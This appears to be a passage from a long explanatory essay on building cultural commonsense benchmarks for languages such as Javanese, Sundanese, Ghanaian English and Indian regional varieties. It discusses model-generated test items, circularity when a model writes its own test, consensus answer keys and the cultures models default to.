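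Six language models wrote most of the stories: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Cohere's Command R+, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2. Each prompt named a topic, gave five example stories and asked for several more that included Javanese or Sundanese cultural values. The researchers collected about 1,000 stories per language from each model. All six models are now more than two years old, and current models would probably write better Javanese.

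They also translated stories from IndoCloze by machine and had people correct the translations used for testing. Finally, native speakers wrote new stories on the same 12 topics that the models had used, from food and weddings to fishing and traditional games. The researchers paid each worker 1.25 million rupiah for roughly eight days of work, about 40% of Indonesia's average monthly minimum wage, so local writing was fairly cheap in this case.

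Native speakers then rated 50 stories per set. They scored fluency and coherence from 0 to 5 and answered yes or no on whether the right ending was valid and the wrong one clearly wrong, and on whether the story had fitting norms, values or symbols. In the preprint, raters found only 14% of the corrected Sundanese translations culturally relevant, compared with 96% of the native stories. For Javanese, the figures were 18% and 66%. The translations' low scores make sense, since a story about two girls in a comic shop is set in Indonesia but has nothing particularly Sundanese about it. GPT-4o's stories matched the native ones on relevance, but a fifth of its Sundanese stories had faulty endings.

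A fifth of 50 stories is only ten, so the true share of faulty endings could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. The raters also disagreed quite often. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.50 on whether Sundanese endings were correct and 0.49 on whether Sundanese stories were relevant. Agreement on Javanese relevance was only 0.23, so it is hard to know whether a third of the native Javanese stories lacked local content. The gap between 14% and 96% is too large for the small sample or the raters' disagreement to explain.

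A story can pass the relevance question just by describing a local dish, though, as the gudeg one does. The example story in the guidelines for writers doesn't require local knowledge either. Laras loves *wedang uwuh*, a spiced drink from Yogyakarta, and drinks it every evening for her health. In the right ending, she enjoys drinking it with friends every evening, and in the wrong one, she avoids drinking it every evening. The wrong ending contradicts the story, so a reader who has never heard of the drink can rule it out.

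Word counts give a better idea of how the generated stories differ from local writing. GPT-4o's vocabulary was about as varied as that of the human writers, and neither GPT-4o nor Claude had any loanwords among its 100 most frequent words, whereas 16% of Mixtral's were loanwords in Sundanese. But the models reused the same few names, and the only terms of respect that appeared consistently were *Pak* and *Bu*, roughly "Mr" and "Mrs", with their variants. The farmer in the ngarambét item is *Mang* Tarya, a more Sundanese way of addressing a man. The most common two-word phrase in the generated stories was "Pak Budi". The third most common three-word phrase was *dina budaya sunda*, "in Sundanese culture", though people don't usually name their own culture when they tell a story about their neighbours.

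### Do the generated stories make good training data?

Pranida and colleagues argue that generated stories are a practical substitute because models learn well from them. To test this, they trained XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2019, on each set of stories and measured how often it chose the right ending. Averaged over all their tests, it scored 72.7% after training on GPT-4o's stories, 69.4% after the translations, and 62.8% after 1,000 Indonesian stories by human writers.

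These averages combine two different tests in each language:

| Training stories | Sundanese, translated test | Sundanese, native test | Javanese, translated test | Javanese, native test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian, by people | 58.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Machine translations | 67.2% | 74.3% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 76.6% | 63.6% | 83.7% |
| Claude | 68.0% | 76.9% | 63.8% | 79.5% |
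| Mixtral | 54.4% | 54.7% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| All six models | 68.3% | 75.3% | 66.0% | 80.6% |

Each test resembles one kind of training data. The translated test and the translated training stories both come from IndoCloze, and the native test shares its topics with the generated stories. This works like the crossed design with the wedding letters, except that the "readers" are copies of one model trained on different stories. The same subtraction gives the home advantage, summed over the two tests. In Javanese, the sum is (83.7 − 63.6) − (65.7 − 70.5) = 24.9, so training on the matching kind of story raised scores by an average of about 12 points per test. In Sundanese, the sum is 2.3, or about one point per test.

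In Sundanese, GPT-4o's stories were hardly better for training than machine translations. The two tied on the translated test, and GPT-4o's stories led by two points on the native test. In Javanese, GPT-4o's stories led by 18 points on the native test but trailed by seven on the translated test.

Part of the Javanese result may come from the models trained on GPT-4o's and Claude's stories learning to prefer endings that repeat the story's words. The word-overlap rule gets 72% of the native Javanese items right and 63.5% of the translated ones, and these models scored almost exactly the same as the rule on the translated test. They must have learned something else too, because they beat the rule by 7 to 11 points on the native test.

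Most of the 12,000 generated stories also seem to have added little, since training on only the 1,220 that an automatic filter kept gave 70.4%, compared with 72.5% for the full set. After training on GPT-4o's or Claude's stories, XLM-R tended to do well on weddings, art and agriculture, and worse on daily activities, death, and fishing and trade.

Essuman and Buys (2025), in *Story Generation with Large Language Models for African Languages*, found a similar trade-off when they trained small models to write stories, some on translated stories and others on stories a language model wrote when prompted. The models trained on prompted stories wrote stories that were at least as coherent and more creative, but generalised less well to text they hadn't seen.

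None of this shows that generated stories would make a good test. Training can tolerate some bad examples because the model learns from the overall pattern, but every faulty test item affects the score. If a fifth of the items had two defensible endings, someone with perfect knowledge would have to guess on those and score about 90%. If the answer key were wrong on a fifth of the items, the same person would score 80%.

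### Volcanic ash instead of snow

In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) compared similar methods of writing multiple-choice questions in Indonesian and Sundanese. They began with about 2,000 English items from CommonsenseQA that contained Western names or places, or concepts that models judged irrelevant in Indonesia. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote these for Indonesia, and Google's translation program turned the Indonesian versions into Sundanese.

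They translated because rewriting directly into Sundanese had failed. In a trial, 90% of the results had errors, and about half of those were inventions. When GPT-4 Turbo had to replace "bald eagle", it produced the Javan hawk-eagle in Indonesian, a good choice, but in Sundanese it produced *garuda puspa*, which means "eagle flower" and isn't the name of anything.

Some of the Indonesian replacements were clever. A question about snow became one about volcanic ash, which also falls from the sky and covers everything. But the model replaced a beaver and many other things with a Komodo dragon, making "komodo" by far the most common replacement. Komodo dragons live on a few islands in eastern Indonesia, far from the Sundanese-speaking part of Java. The model seems to have used Indonesia's most famous animal when it had no close equivalent.

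In another version, 12 people from Java and Bali wrote questions. Each had lived for at least 15 years in a region where people speak the relevant language. The researchers gave them 750 concepts in five categories (food, places, culture, history and activities), and two people wrote a question for each concept. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote questions from the same concepts, this time directly in each language.

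The researchers checked samples of the model-made questions and counted any error, even a typo, as a failure. In Indonesian, 75% of the questions adapted from English and 69% of the newly written ones had no errors. In Sundanese, which has less training text, the figures were 15% and 51%, so adapting English questions worked much worse than writing new ones. Most errors in the new Sundanese questions concerned fluency, and most in the Indonesian ones were small typos, so these rates reflect the model's command of each language more than its knowledge of customs.

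The more serious problem was that GPT-4 Turbo's questions were too easy. Putri and colleagues conclude that these questions show adequate general knowledge but are less culturally "deep" than those people wrote from the same concepts. Models also scored higher on them. To take an invented example, a model given the concept "yellow rice" might write a question about when people serve it, while a local writer might ask who receives the top of the rice cone. Many open models still did poorly on GPT-4 Turbo's questions, so such a test can separate weaker models from stronger ones.

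mCSQA, the source of the Japanese item about old people's word for "me", uses models in a more limited way. Sakai and colleagues started from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts with entries in many languages. Language models wrote questions from these entries, refined the answers and did the first round of checking, and people verified the results. This cost much less than writing everything by hand. It also gave the models material they hadn't chosen themselves, although ConceptNet has much more on some languages than on others.

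### How many drafts survive

Some of the groups that contributed to *Global PIQA* drafted items with language models. One group kept 22.0% of its drafts and another kept 14.6%. To get 100 finished items at those rates, the first group would have to read about 455 drafts and the second about 685.

| Drafts | What counted as passing | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Items by local writers for IndoCulture | A partner answered correctly and the makers approved | 77% |
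| GPT-4o's Sundanese stories | Right ending valid, wrong ending clearly wrong | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's Indonesian questions | No errors at all | 69% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's Sundanese questions | No errors at all | 51% |
| English questions adapted, then translated into Sundanese | No errors at all | 15% |
| Models' drafts in two *Global PIQA* groups | The group chose to keep the item | 22.0% and 14.6% |

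The studies judged items by different standards, so we can't use the table to rank the methods. A native speaker could fix many of the Sundanese questions in seconds, and the Sundanese stories had to meet only one condition. The *Global PIQA* rates are probably closest to what a test maker should expect, because the groups were deciding whether an item was good enough to publish.

At such rates, drafting with a model may not save any work. Koto and colleagues expected their students to write about a hundred stories in a full working day. A reviewer who had to get a hundred good items from 685 drafts in that time would have about 40 seconds to read and correct each one. The target for the students was probably too optimistic, since three of the seven didn't finish, and the students' stories also needed checking. But reading hundreds of weak drafts is tedious, and a tired reviewer is likely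 to let more of them through.

### What the model leaves out

Reviewers can deal with bad drafts, but it is harder for them to notice items that a model never writes. If a model hasn't learned that children in Jakarta kiss their parents' hands before school, it won't write an item about it, and reviewers won't see that one is missing. The finished test then covers mainly what the model has already learned, and a high score on it partly reflects how the test was made.

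To see the effect on scores, suppose a community has 100 practices, each tested by one two-option item. Models A and B each know 70 of the practices, with 50 in common. Both answer correctly when they know the practice and guess when they don't. Local writers draw on all 100 practices, while model A can write items only about the 70 it knows.

| | Test by local writers | Test written by model A |
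|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 100% |
| Model B | 85% | 86% |

The models are equally knowledgeable, but on A's test A appears to be 14 points ahead and to know as much as a local person. Real models overlap more than this because they learn from much of the same text, so related models would probably all get inflated scores, with a smaller advantage for the one that wrote the test.

Having local people check the items can strengthen this effect. A model also writes items about practices it has misunderstood, and its answers to these would match its own key but not an accurate one. Reviewers rightly remove these items, which leaves mostly items about practices the model has understood correctly.

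Putri and colleagues' results fit this account, since the model-written questions were less challenging for GPT-4 models, among others. But a strong model would do better on easier questions whoever wrote them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to have two equally strong models each write a test and then answer both. If each model did better on its own test, circularity would be the more likely cause.

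Human writers, such as IndoCulture's young graduates, also leave things out, and a model might well suggest practices they have never seen. But the human writers' gaps have no particular connection with the gaps of the models that later take the test. They make the test narrower without giving its author an advantage, as a model's gaps could if it took a test it had written.

The language of the prompt may affect what a model leaves out. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* extracted chains of cultural knowledge from language models, on topics such as breakfast, dowries and what happens before and after a wedding. The chains were better in English, even for Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic culture. Giving them to smaller models improved cultural reasoning and story writing, most of all when the chains were in English. A model that writes directly in Sundanese may therefore omit things it could have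 described in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev found the opposite with factual questions, which most models answered better in the local language. Recalling a fact when asked may be a different task from coming up with a practice to write about.

*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) had two widely used models write stories in the style of three very different Indian regional traditions. Each model's stories were closer to real stories from their own tradition than to those of the other two, so the models had learned something about each one. But stories written for different traditions were more alike than the traditions would suggest, with similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.66. Prompting in the regional language made the stories less faithful to the tradition in every case. A local test built from such stories could vary the dress, food and place names while repeating a similar plot.

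### What reviewers can and can't repair

Native speakers can fix bad grammar, loanwords and wrong facts, and spot an ending marked wrong that is actually true. They can replace a Komodo dragon in a story with a house gecko. If they answer each item without seeing the answer key, they will also catch many ambiguous ones.

Like the COPAL-ID writers, they are not as good at judging whether an item requires local knowledge, so people from elsewhere would also have to answer the items.

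Using another model as the reviewer doesn't solve this either. In the knowledge-chain study, GPT-4o's ratings of stories in Indonesian, Chinese and Arabic correlated at 0.7 to 0.9 with human ratings, which is good enough for a first pass. For stories in English, the correlations were sometimes zero or negative (−0.6 for the fluency of Egyptian stories), partly because the human raters were less consistent. In any case, a model can correctly rate a story as coherent even if the custom in it is invented, and a reviewing model trained on similar text will probably have the same gaps as the writing model.

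Practices the model leaves out are the hardest problem to fix, because reviewers see only what the model wrote. Benchmark builders have to start with a list of practices from another source, such as interviews, a survey like Acharya and colleagues' atlas, or a diary of an ordinary week. The model can then suggest wordings and distractors for each practice. Permadi and colleagues did roughly this when they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn human-written IndoCulture items into two-step questions. The model's questions may still be shallower than a local writer's, as they were in Putri and colleagues' study, so people should at least choose which detail of each practice to ask about.

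Drafts that reviewers reject for cultural errors can also be useful. If a model writes that guests at a certain ceremony bring money and a local reviewer corrects this to rice, "rice" can be the right answer and "money" the distractor. Such a distractor is plausible to an outsider, which human writers find hard to achieve, and the item tests something that at least one model got wrong. Too many of these items would make the test unfair to the model that made the mistakes, so the drafts should come from several models.

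Test makers can also measure the effect of model drafting if they record who drafted each item. They could have local people write, say, a hundred items on the same topics and compare models' scores on the two sets. If every model scores higher on the model-drafted items, those items are probably easier. If the drafting model gains much more than the others, the test probably favours it.

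## Whose answer counts as correct?

When a local reviewer changes the gift in a story from money to rice, the answer key reflects one person's view of the custom. Another guest at the same ceremony might have said money. No outside authority can settle the disagreement, because a custom is whatever its followers do. Test makers therefore need a rule for combining many people's answers into one key, and a way to identify questions that have no single correct answer.

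### An answer key made from agreement

Anthropologists had this problem before test makers did, since they often study practices whose right answers they don't know. In 1986 Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory, which defines the correct answer as the one the group shares. Without an answer key, researchers ask everyone the same questions and use the pattern of agreement to work out the shared answers and how well each person knows them. This works because people who know their culture well usually give the same answer, while people who are guessing match only by chance.

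The simplest version covers questions with two options. Person *i* knows the shared answer to a fraction *c*ᵢ of the questions, which anthropologists call the person's cultural competence, and guesses the rest. Two people agree whenever both know the answer, and half the time when at least one is guessing:

agreement between *i* and *j* = *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ + (1 − *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) ÷ 2

Suppose that Ama, Kofi and Esi answer 200 questions. Ama agrees with Kofi on 136 of them and with Esi on 127, while Kofi and Esi agree on 112. The formula gives 0.36 for the product of Ama's and Kofi's competences, 0.27 for Ama's and Esi's, and 0.12 for Kofi's and Esi's. Their competences are therefore 0.9 for Ama, 0.4 for Kofi and 0.3 for Esi. If Kofi and Esi give one answer to a question and Ama gives the other, Ama loses a majority vote but wins a vote weighted by competence, 0.9 to 0.7.

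Real answers never fit the formula exactly, so researchers look for the competences that fit best. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) describes a common method in which researchers tabulate how closely each pair of respondents agrees, extract the strongest pattern in the table, and use each person's weight in that pattern as their competence. The consensus answer is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that high competence means a person's answers are close to the majority's, which doesn't prove that the person knows more. Someone who remembers how people performed a ritual before it changed would get a low score.

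The theory assumes that the group shares one answer key. If half the respondents follow one tradition and half another, the table contains two strong patterns, and Pothugunta and Lalor take this as a sign that there is no consensus. Other researchers allow for several shared keys, as in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) and *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024).

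Most benchmark makers use a consensus threshold, the share of respondents who must give the same answer before it enters the answer key. A threshold needs only a count, so it works on one item at a time. Cultural consensus theory needs many questions to estimate respondents' competence, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out. But a threshold gives a newcomer's answer as much weight as an expert's. It also can't distinguish five unsure people from a group in which three follow one tradition and two follow another.

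### Susu box or piggy bank

In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) used cultural consensus theory to guide the design of AMAMMERE (Akan for "culture"), a test of everyday knowledge in Ghana and the United States. Many people in both countries use English, so the researchers could compare the two countries without translation. FORK (Palta and Rudinger, 2023), an earlier, small set of questions about food customs, also signals a culture by changing details in a commonsense question.

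Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, picked 200 questions from three English benchmarks: 77 from CommonsenseQA, 70 from PIQA and 53 from Social IQA, which is about social situations. The researchers wrote a Ghanaian, an American and a neutral version of each. For example, a question about saving coins refers to pesewas in the Ghanaian version, pennies in the American one and coins in the neutral one.

Volunteers, 140 from Ghana and 101 from the United States, then supplied and checked the answers in three rounds:

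1. They wrote a right answer and a plausible wrong one for their own country.
2. They rated the collected answers from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).
3. They chose the best of four options, which were a right answer and a distractor from each country.

For the coins, Ghanaians rated a susu box 5.0 and Americans rated a piggy bank 5.0. A susu box is a savings box named after an informal way of saving in West Africa. The distractors were an asanka (a clay grinding bowl) and a wishing well.

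In the last round, between four and seven people from each country answered each question. A question passed if at least three quarters of them picked the answer that their country had rated highest. Volunteers' comments had by then led to 25 extra questions, bringing the total to 225, and 175 of these passed. Each has three versions, which makes 525 items.

Acquaye and colleagues first gave models the neutral versions, for which the Ghanaian and the American answer are equally correct. They also ran a control in which the models saw the four options but no question. The table shows how often five of the eight models chose each country's right answer, and the rest of their choices were distractors:

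| Model | Options only: Ghanaian | Options only: US | With neutral question: Ghanaian | With neutral question: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 42% | 42% | 23% | 69% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 40% | 39% | 30% | 59% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 38% | 36% | 31% | 60% |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 35% | 33% | 28% | 57% |
| RoBERTa | 25% | 35% | 30% | 51% |

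Llama 3 did not prefer the American answers when it saw them without the question. When it also saw the question, which mentioned neither country, it chose the American answer three times as often as the Ghanaian one. This suggests that the American answers were not simply better written. RoBERTa is the exception, perhaps because the researchers had trained it on the three source benchmarks.

The control can't rule out every other explanation. The questions come from American benchmarks, so a neutral version may still describe a situation more typical of American life. The original questions and answers have also been online for years, so models may have learned some of those pairs.

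Naming the country helped. With the Ghanaian versions, Llama 3 chose the Ghanaian answer 60% of the time and the American one 33%. With the American versions, it chose the American answer 77% of the time. When the only options were the Ghanaian answer and the Ghanaian distractor, it was right 88% of the time, so it could usually recognise the Ghanaian answer but often chose the American one when both were available. One question is how Kojo can make Bronya (Christmas) more magical for his family. The Ghanaian answer is plenty of food, drinks and fun games, but five of the seven models whose replies the researchers list chose a decorated tree and porch.

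AMAMMERE can't show how often Ghanaians and Americans disagree about everyday life. Acquaye picked the questions because she expected Ghanaians to reject the answer in the original key. When the two countries' top-rated answers were alike, the researchers moved down the list until they found contrasting answers. Both steps make sense for testing whether a model adapts to a country, but they select for disagreement. Estimating how common disagreement is would require asking both groups questions drawn at random from the original benchmarks.

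### The answers models give by default

A model's default culture is the community whose answers it gives when a question doesn't name a community. For the models that Acquaye and colleagues tested in English, the default was the United States.

Newer models have a similar tendency in other languages. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 44 questions in 12 languages. The answers depend on the country, as with the emergency phone number or the end of the tax year, but the questions never named one. Outside English, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, though it matches the local answer only 26% of the time. In 17.5% of replies, a model gave the local answer and added the American one, which does little harm. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. These questions are about laws and other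 facts, so the percentages may not apply to common sense.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that models default to some countries over others that share the same language. Models asked in French favoured France over Haiti and Mali, and models asked in Spanish favoured Spain and Mexico over Honduras and Bolivia. They generally favoured countries with more people. Training models to follow instructions made their answers more American, but it reduced the inequality between countries that share a language.

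The language of a question can itself change a model's answer. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) asked three models from 2024 the same everyday questions in eight languages, with references to countries removed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means the same answer in every language, the models' consistency was only 0.31, 0.41 and 0.58. Giving the models a nationality raised these figures by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. In one of their examples, a British user who asks about literature gets Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish.

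A model may default to a country other than its developer's. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that when the prompt named no country, DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, answered a values survey far more like Americans than like Chinese people. The default can also be a country other than the United States. *CulTrace* (2025) examines which country a model associates with a question internally, and reports that a small Llama model wrongly defaulted to Japan and a small Gemma model to the United States.

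The right default isn't obvious. The United States has about ten times as many people as Ghana, so a model that guessed where an English speaker lived would choose American answers more often than Ghanaian ones. An even split would be fair to the two countries but less useful to most people who ask. A person can answer that it depends on the country, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that.

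### Five regions of India

*Common to Whom?* looks for disagreement within one country, India. To build its benchmark, INDICA, the researchers divided the country into North, South, East, West and Central, and recruited five people from each region through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All 25 answered the same 611 questions in their own words. The subjects ranged from festivals, food and clothing to traffic and finance, and came from a catalogue that anthropologists use. Choosing questions this way is more even-handed than looking for ones that people will disagree about, although the researchers did leave out questions that they didn't consider culturally grounded.

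An answer counted as a region's answer if at least four of the region's five respondents gave essentially that answer. GPT-4o sorted the responses first, and two of the researchers then checked every case. They overruled GPT-4o on 29% of its comparisons between regions, almost always because it had judged the regions' answers to agree and the researchers disagreed.

The benchmark contains the 515 questions that had a consensus answer in at least one region. Only 132 of them had a consensus answer in all five regions, and for 52 of those 132 the answer was the same everywhere, which gives the headline figure of 39.4% nationwide agreement. An appendix gives different counts, 49 out of 106. The 52 questions are only 10% of the 515, but 383 of the 515 lack a consensus answer in at least one region, so they can't show whether all five agree.

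The figures for individual subjects are lower because the makers divided by all the questions on a subject, including those without five regional answers. A missing consensus therefore counts as a difference between regions. Agreement ranges from 22.6% for traffic and transport to 1.8% for festivals and rituals.

Some of the differences also depend on how strictly the researchers compared answers. They counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. Asked for the most common gift to new parents, respondents said jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery and sweets in Central India. Bangles are jewellery, so the difference between North and South may partly reflect how specific people chose to be. Other differences are plainly real, such as the games people associate with harvest festivals,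 which are jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, in the South and kite flying in Central India.

The makers then asked eight models each question, naming the region, and gave each answer full, half or no credit. The models, which included Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5.2, gave fully correct answers only 13.4% to 20.9% of the time, but scored between 49.5% and 52.6% with half credit included.

Neither figure is a good estimate of what the models know. The grading model had instructions to give only half credit when an answer contained accurate information that wasn't in the key. For example, a model that said students usually stay in one classroom while teachers rotate lost half the credit for adding that some secondary schools do it differently. When the researchers examined 100 half-credit answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 contained too much rather than too little. The fully correct score therefore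 measures brevity as well as knowledge. The higher score can overstate what the models know, because an answer can earn half credit even if the added details are wrong. Only 11% to 18% of answers received no credit.

To find the models' default region, the makers took 79 questions on which at least three regions gave different answers, and offered those answers as options without naming the regions. A model with no preference would choose each region about 20% of the time. All eight models chose Central India (25% to 29%) and the North (22% to 26%) more often than that, and most chose the West and East less often. The makers suggest that this is because Hindi, the main language of the North and Central regions, dominates Indian text on the web, but they didn't test this.

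The prompt may explain part of this result, because it asked for the most appropriate answer about Indian practices, and a sensible reply is the practice that most regions share. Answers from North and Central India match each other more often than those from any other pair of regions, so a model that replied this way would appear to favour them. But answers from the West match both nearly as often, and the West was still the most underrepresented in the models' answers, so this can't be the whole explanation. The sample is also smaller than it seems, because the statistical tests count 30 repetitions of each of the 79 questions as separate evidence.

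### What four out of five can show

INDICA's threshold sounds lenient, but it fails often even when regions don't differ. Suppose that 80% of people in every region follow a practice. The probability that at least four of five randomly chosen respondents name it is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.74

so about a quarter of the time a region has no consensus answer. All five regions have to pass for a question to count towards nationwide agreement, and the probability of that is 0.74⁵, or only 22%. The table gives the same calculation for other shares, along with a looser threshold of three out of five:

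| Share who follow the practice in every region | One region passes (4 of 5) | All five regions pass (4 of 5) | All five regions pass (3 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 0.4% | 15% |
| 70% | 53% | 4% | 41% |
| 80% | 74% | 22% | 74% |
| 90% | 92% | 65% | 96% |
| 95% | 98% | 89% | 99% |

A practice that four in five people follow in every region of India would therefore usually drop out of the comparison. So a lack of consensus is weak evidence of regional difference, and the low figures for festivals and food partly reflect the threshold.

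Chance can also make regions look different when they aren't, but this is much rarer. Suppose that 70% of people in every region follow one practice and 30% follow another. All five regions would have a consensus answer about 5.5% of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases at least one region would have settled on the minority practice. If all 611 questions were like this, about eight would show a regional difference that didn't exist. The makers found 80. Even allowing for their strict comparisons, chance is unlikely to explain most of these, so the 132 questions are fairly good evidence that some everyday practices vary by region, but poor evidence of how many do.

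Recruiting more people doesn't fix the problem if the threshold stays at 80%. When exactly 80% of people follow a practice, a larger sample still falls below the threshold about half the time. With 16 out of 20 required, all five regions would pass only 10% of the time. For a practice that 90% follow, the larger sample raises that chance from 65% to 80%. Test makers should therefore decide how widely shared a practice has to be and set the threshold somewhat below that.

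Every question should also have the same number of respondents. AMAMMERE's threshold of three quarters requires agreement from three of four respondents on some questions and six of seven on others. A practice that 80% of people follow would pass 82% of the time with four respondents and 58% of the time with seven. More Ghanaians than Americans volunteered for the final round, so the test was probably stricter for Ghanaian answers.

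INDICA's data would suit a full consensus analysis, because the same five people in each region answered all 611 questions. Researchers could estimate each person's competence and check whether the region has one shared answer key or two. The estimates would be rough with only five people per region, but they would use information that a count of four out of five ignores.

### Two thousand Americans

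Disagreement doesn't stop at regional borders. Nguyen and colleagues used ratings from 2,046 people in the United States, who judged 4,407 short statements. For each one, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most others would. Each person rated 50 statements, and each statement had about 23 ratings. The researchers calculated how much of a statement was common sense as follows:

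consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

score = √(consensus × share who correctly predict the majority)

A conventional benchmark would need a right answer for both "Experience is imperative to run a country" and "Eighty percent of success is showing up", but people agreed with the first much more than the second. For the first, 86% agreed, which gives a consensus of 0.73, and 95% expected most others to agree, so the score is 0.83. For the second, only 12 of 21 people agreed, which gives a consensus of 0.14.

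To see how stable these scores are, the researchers repeatedly split the people into two random halves and compared the halves' scores. The correlation averaged 0.60. Part of the gap from 1 is noise, since each half had only about 11 ratings per statement. The standard correction for this gives about 0.75 for the full group. Nearly a third of the statements were aphorisms or came from political campaign emails, and people agreed more on facts than on opinions, so a test like PIQA should produce less disagreement.

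The researchers also asked the two questions of 35 models, most of them from 2022 to 2024. When they scored each model as if it were a respondent, 25 of the 35 fell below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. The best models' scores for the statements had a correlation of 0.43 with people's scores.

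A low score here doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks common sense. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree, and a thoughtful person might do the same. For cultural knowledge, predicting what people think matters more than agreeing with them. A model should be able to predict that people in Central India say silk is auspicious, but it doesn't need to agree.

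Existing answer keys also often differ from people's judgements. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, and their judgements matched the published key 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 68% on Social IQA, one of AMAMMERE's sources, where guessing would give 33%. The researchers chose benchmarks about subjective matters such as humour and morality, so other kinds of test probably have better keys.

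### Several keys, graded answers or fewer items

Giving each community its own answer key solves the problem that AMAMMERE and INDICA were built to expose. IndoCulture does this by province and ArabCulture by country. Each question then has to name the community. Otherwise, two keys can show which community's answer a model gave, but not whether that answer was wrong.

Even with a separate answer key for each community, a question can have several good answers. New parents, for example, can receive both clothes and sweets. Annotators for *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) judged each option on its own, by whether it was a valid answer and whether an average adult could be expected to know it, so a question can have more than one right answer. This seems better than INDICA's approach for practices that people combine, because a model doesn't lose credit for naming a second gift.

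Graded answers replace the single right answer with the share of people who chose each option. Ying and colleagues recommend this for subjective questions. In one of their items, the answer key labels a remark unsupportive, but people on average rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know which norms are universal and which are specific to a culture, includes all three annotators' votes on each of its 3,323 norms. Only 85 norms have a split vote, but the annotators were confirming a label they could already see, and the makers had removed norms on which fewer than two thirds agreed.

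Average ratings can hide disagreement. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated how culturally appropriate models' replies were, from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 most contested replies received at least one 1 and one 5. One reply, to a question about whether a man can marry two women at the same time, received ratings of 1, 1 and 5, which average 2.3 although no one gave it a 2 or a 3.

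Graded scoring can also favor the less useful model. Suppose that 70% of a community removes its shoes at a friend's door. A model that always says people remove them is 30 points away from the community's split, while a model that is evenly divided between the two answers is only 20 points away and scores better, even though the first model would be more useful to a visitor. The human shares are uncertain too. If the true share is 70%, a sample of five respondents will typically put it about 20 points too high or too low, and a sample of 23 about 10 points. Graded scoring therefore needs many more respondents per question than a threshold does, and it suits questions about how common a practice is better than questions about what to do.

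Models may be poor at reproducing disagreement among people. Pothugunta and Lalor compared ten models with people in ten countries on the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. On religious values, the models' consensus answers matched people's on at least 80% of questions, but the models agreed with one another more closely than people did. Each prompt steered the models towards a particular country, so some of this uniformity is expected. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern without such prompts. Several models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for statements that divided people.

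Defining smaller communities reduces disagreement only if the new borders follow real differences. INDICA's South region covers Tamil Nadu, Kerala, Karnataka and several other states and territories with different languages and festivals, so splitting it would probably help. But religion, caste, age and city life also divide people who live in the same place. Dividing Jakarta into smaller areas would not remove the difference that led the Indonesian writers to reject the item about where people pray on a Sunday. Using smaller groups also requires more respondents in total. Twenty people in each of India's 28 states would be 560, compared with INDICA's 25.

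The simplest response is to drop contested items, as COPA and the Story Cloze Test did, because a question with no accepted answer can't be used to judge whether a model is right. AMAMMERE dropped 50 of its 225 questions, and INDICA dropped 96 of 611. This becomes a problem when people from different communities are pooled before deciding what is contested. If Ghanaians and Americans had voted together on where to keep coins, neither the susu box nor the piggy bank would have reached three quarters of the votes, and the question would have been dropped. Separate votes keep it because each group agrees within itself. Publishing the votes on dropped items would let other researchers check whether people were unsure or a minority had a settled answer of its own.

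## Does a low score come from the language, the culture or the reasoning?

A wrong answer doesn't show why the model failed, even when the answer key is sound. Suppose the item about Mang Tarya's son, who has to work out when the rice field is next due for weeding, is in Sundanese. A model could misread the Sundanese. It could understand the text but not know that farmers weed again about fifty days after planting. Or it could know the calendar and still get the subtraction wrong.

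Models with different weaknesses can therefore get the same score. Suppose every item on a two-option test is like this one. Model A can interpret the language of only 60% of the items but has learned all the practices. Model B can interpret the language of every item but has learned only 60% of the practices. Both guess on the other 40% and get half of those right, so both score 80%. Model C can interpret every item and has learned all the practices but reasons correctly on only 80% of the items, so it also scores 80%. Model A needs more Sundanese text and model B needs more text about Sundanese life, but model C needs neither.

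To separate these causes, testers change one thing and keep the rest the same:

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | Cause it can isolate | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language of the questions | The situations and answers | Language | A bad translation, or a language that hints at the place |
| The names, foods and currencies in a sum | The numbers and the language | Unfamiliar details | A model's memory of the original wording |
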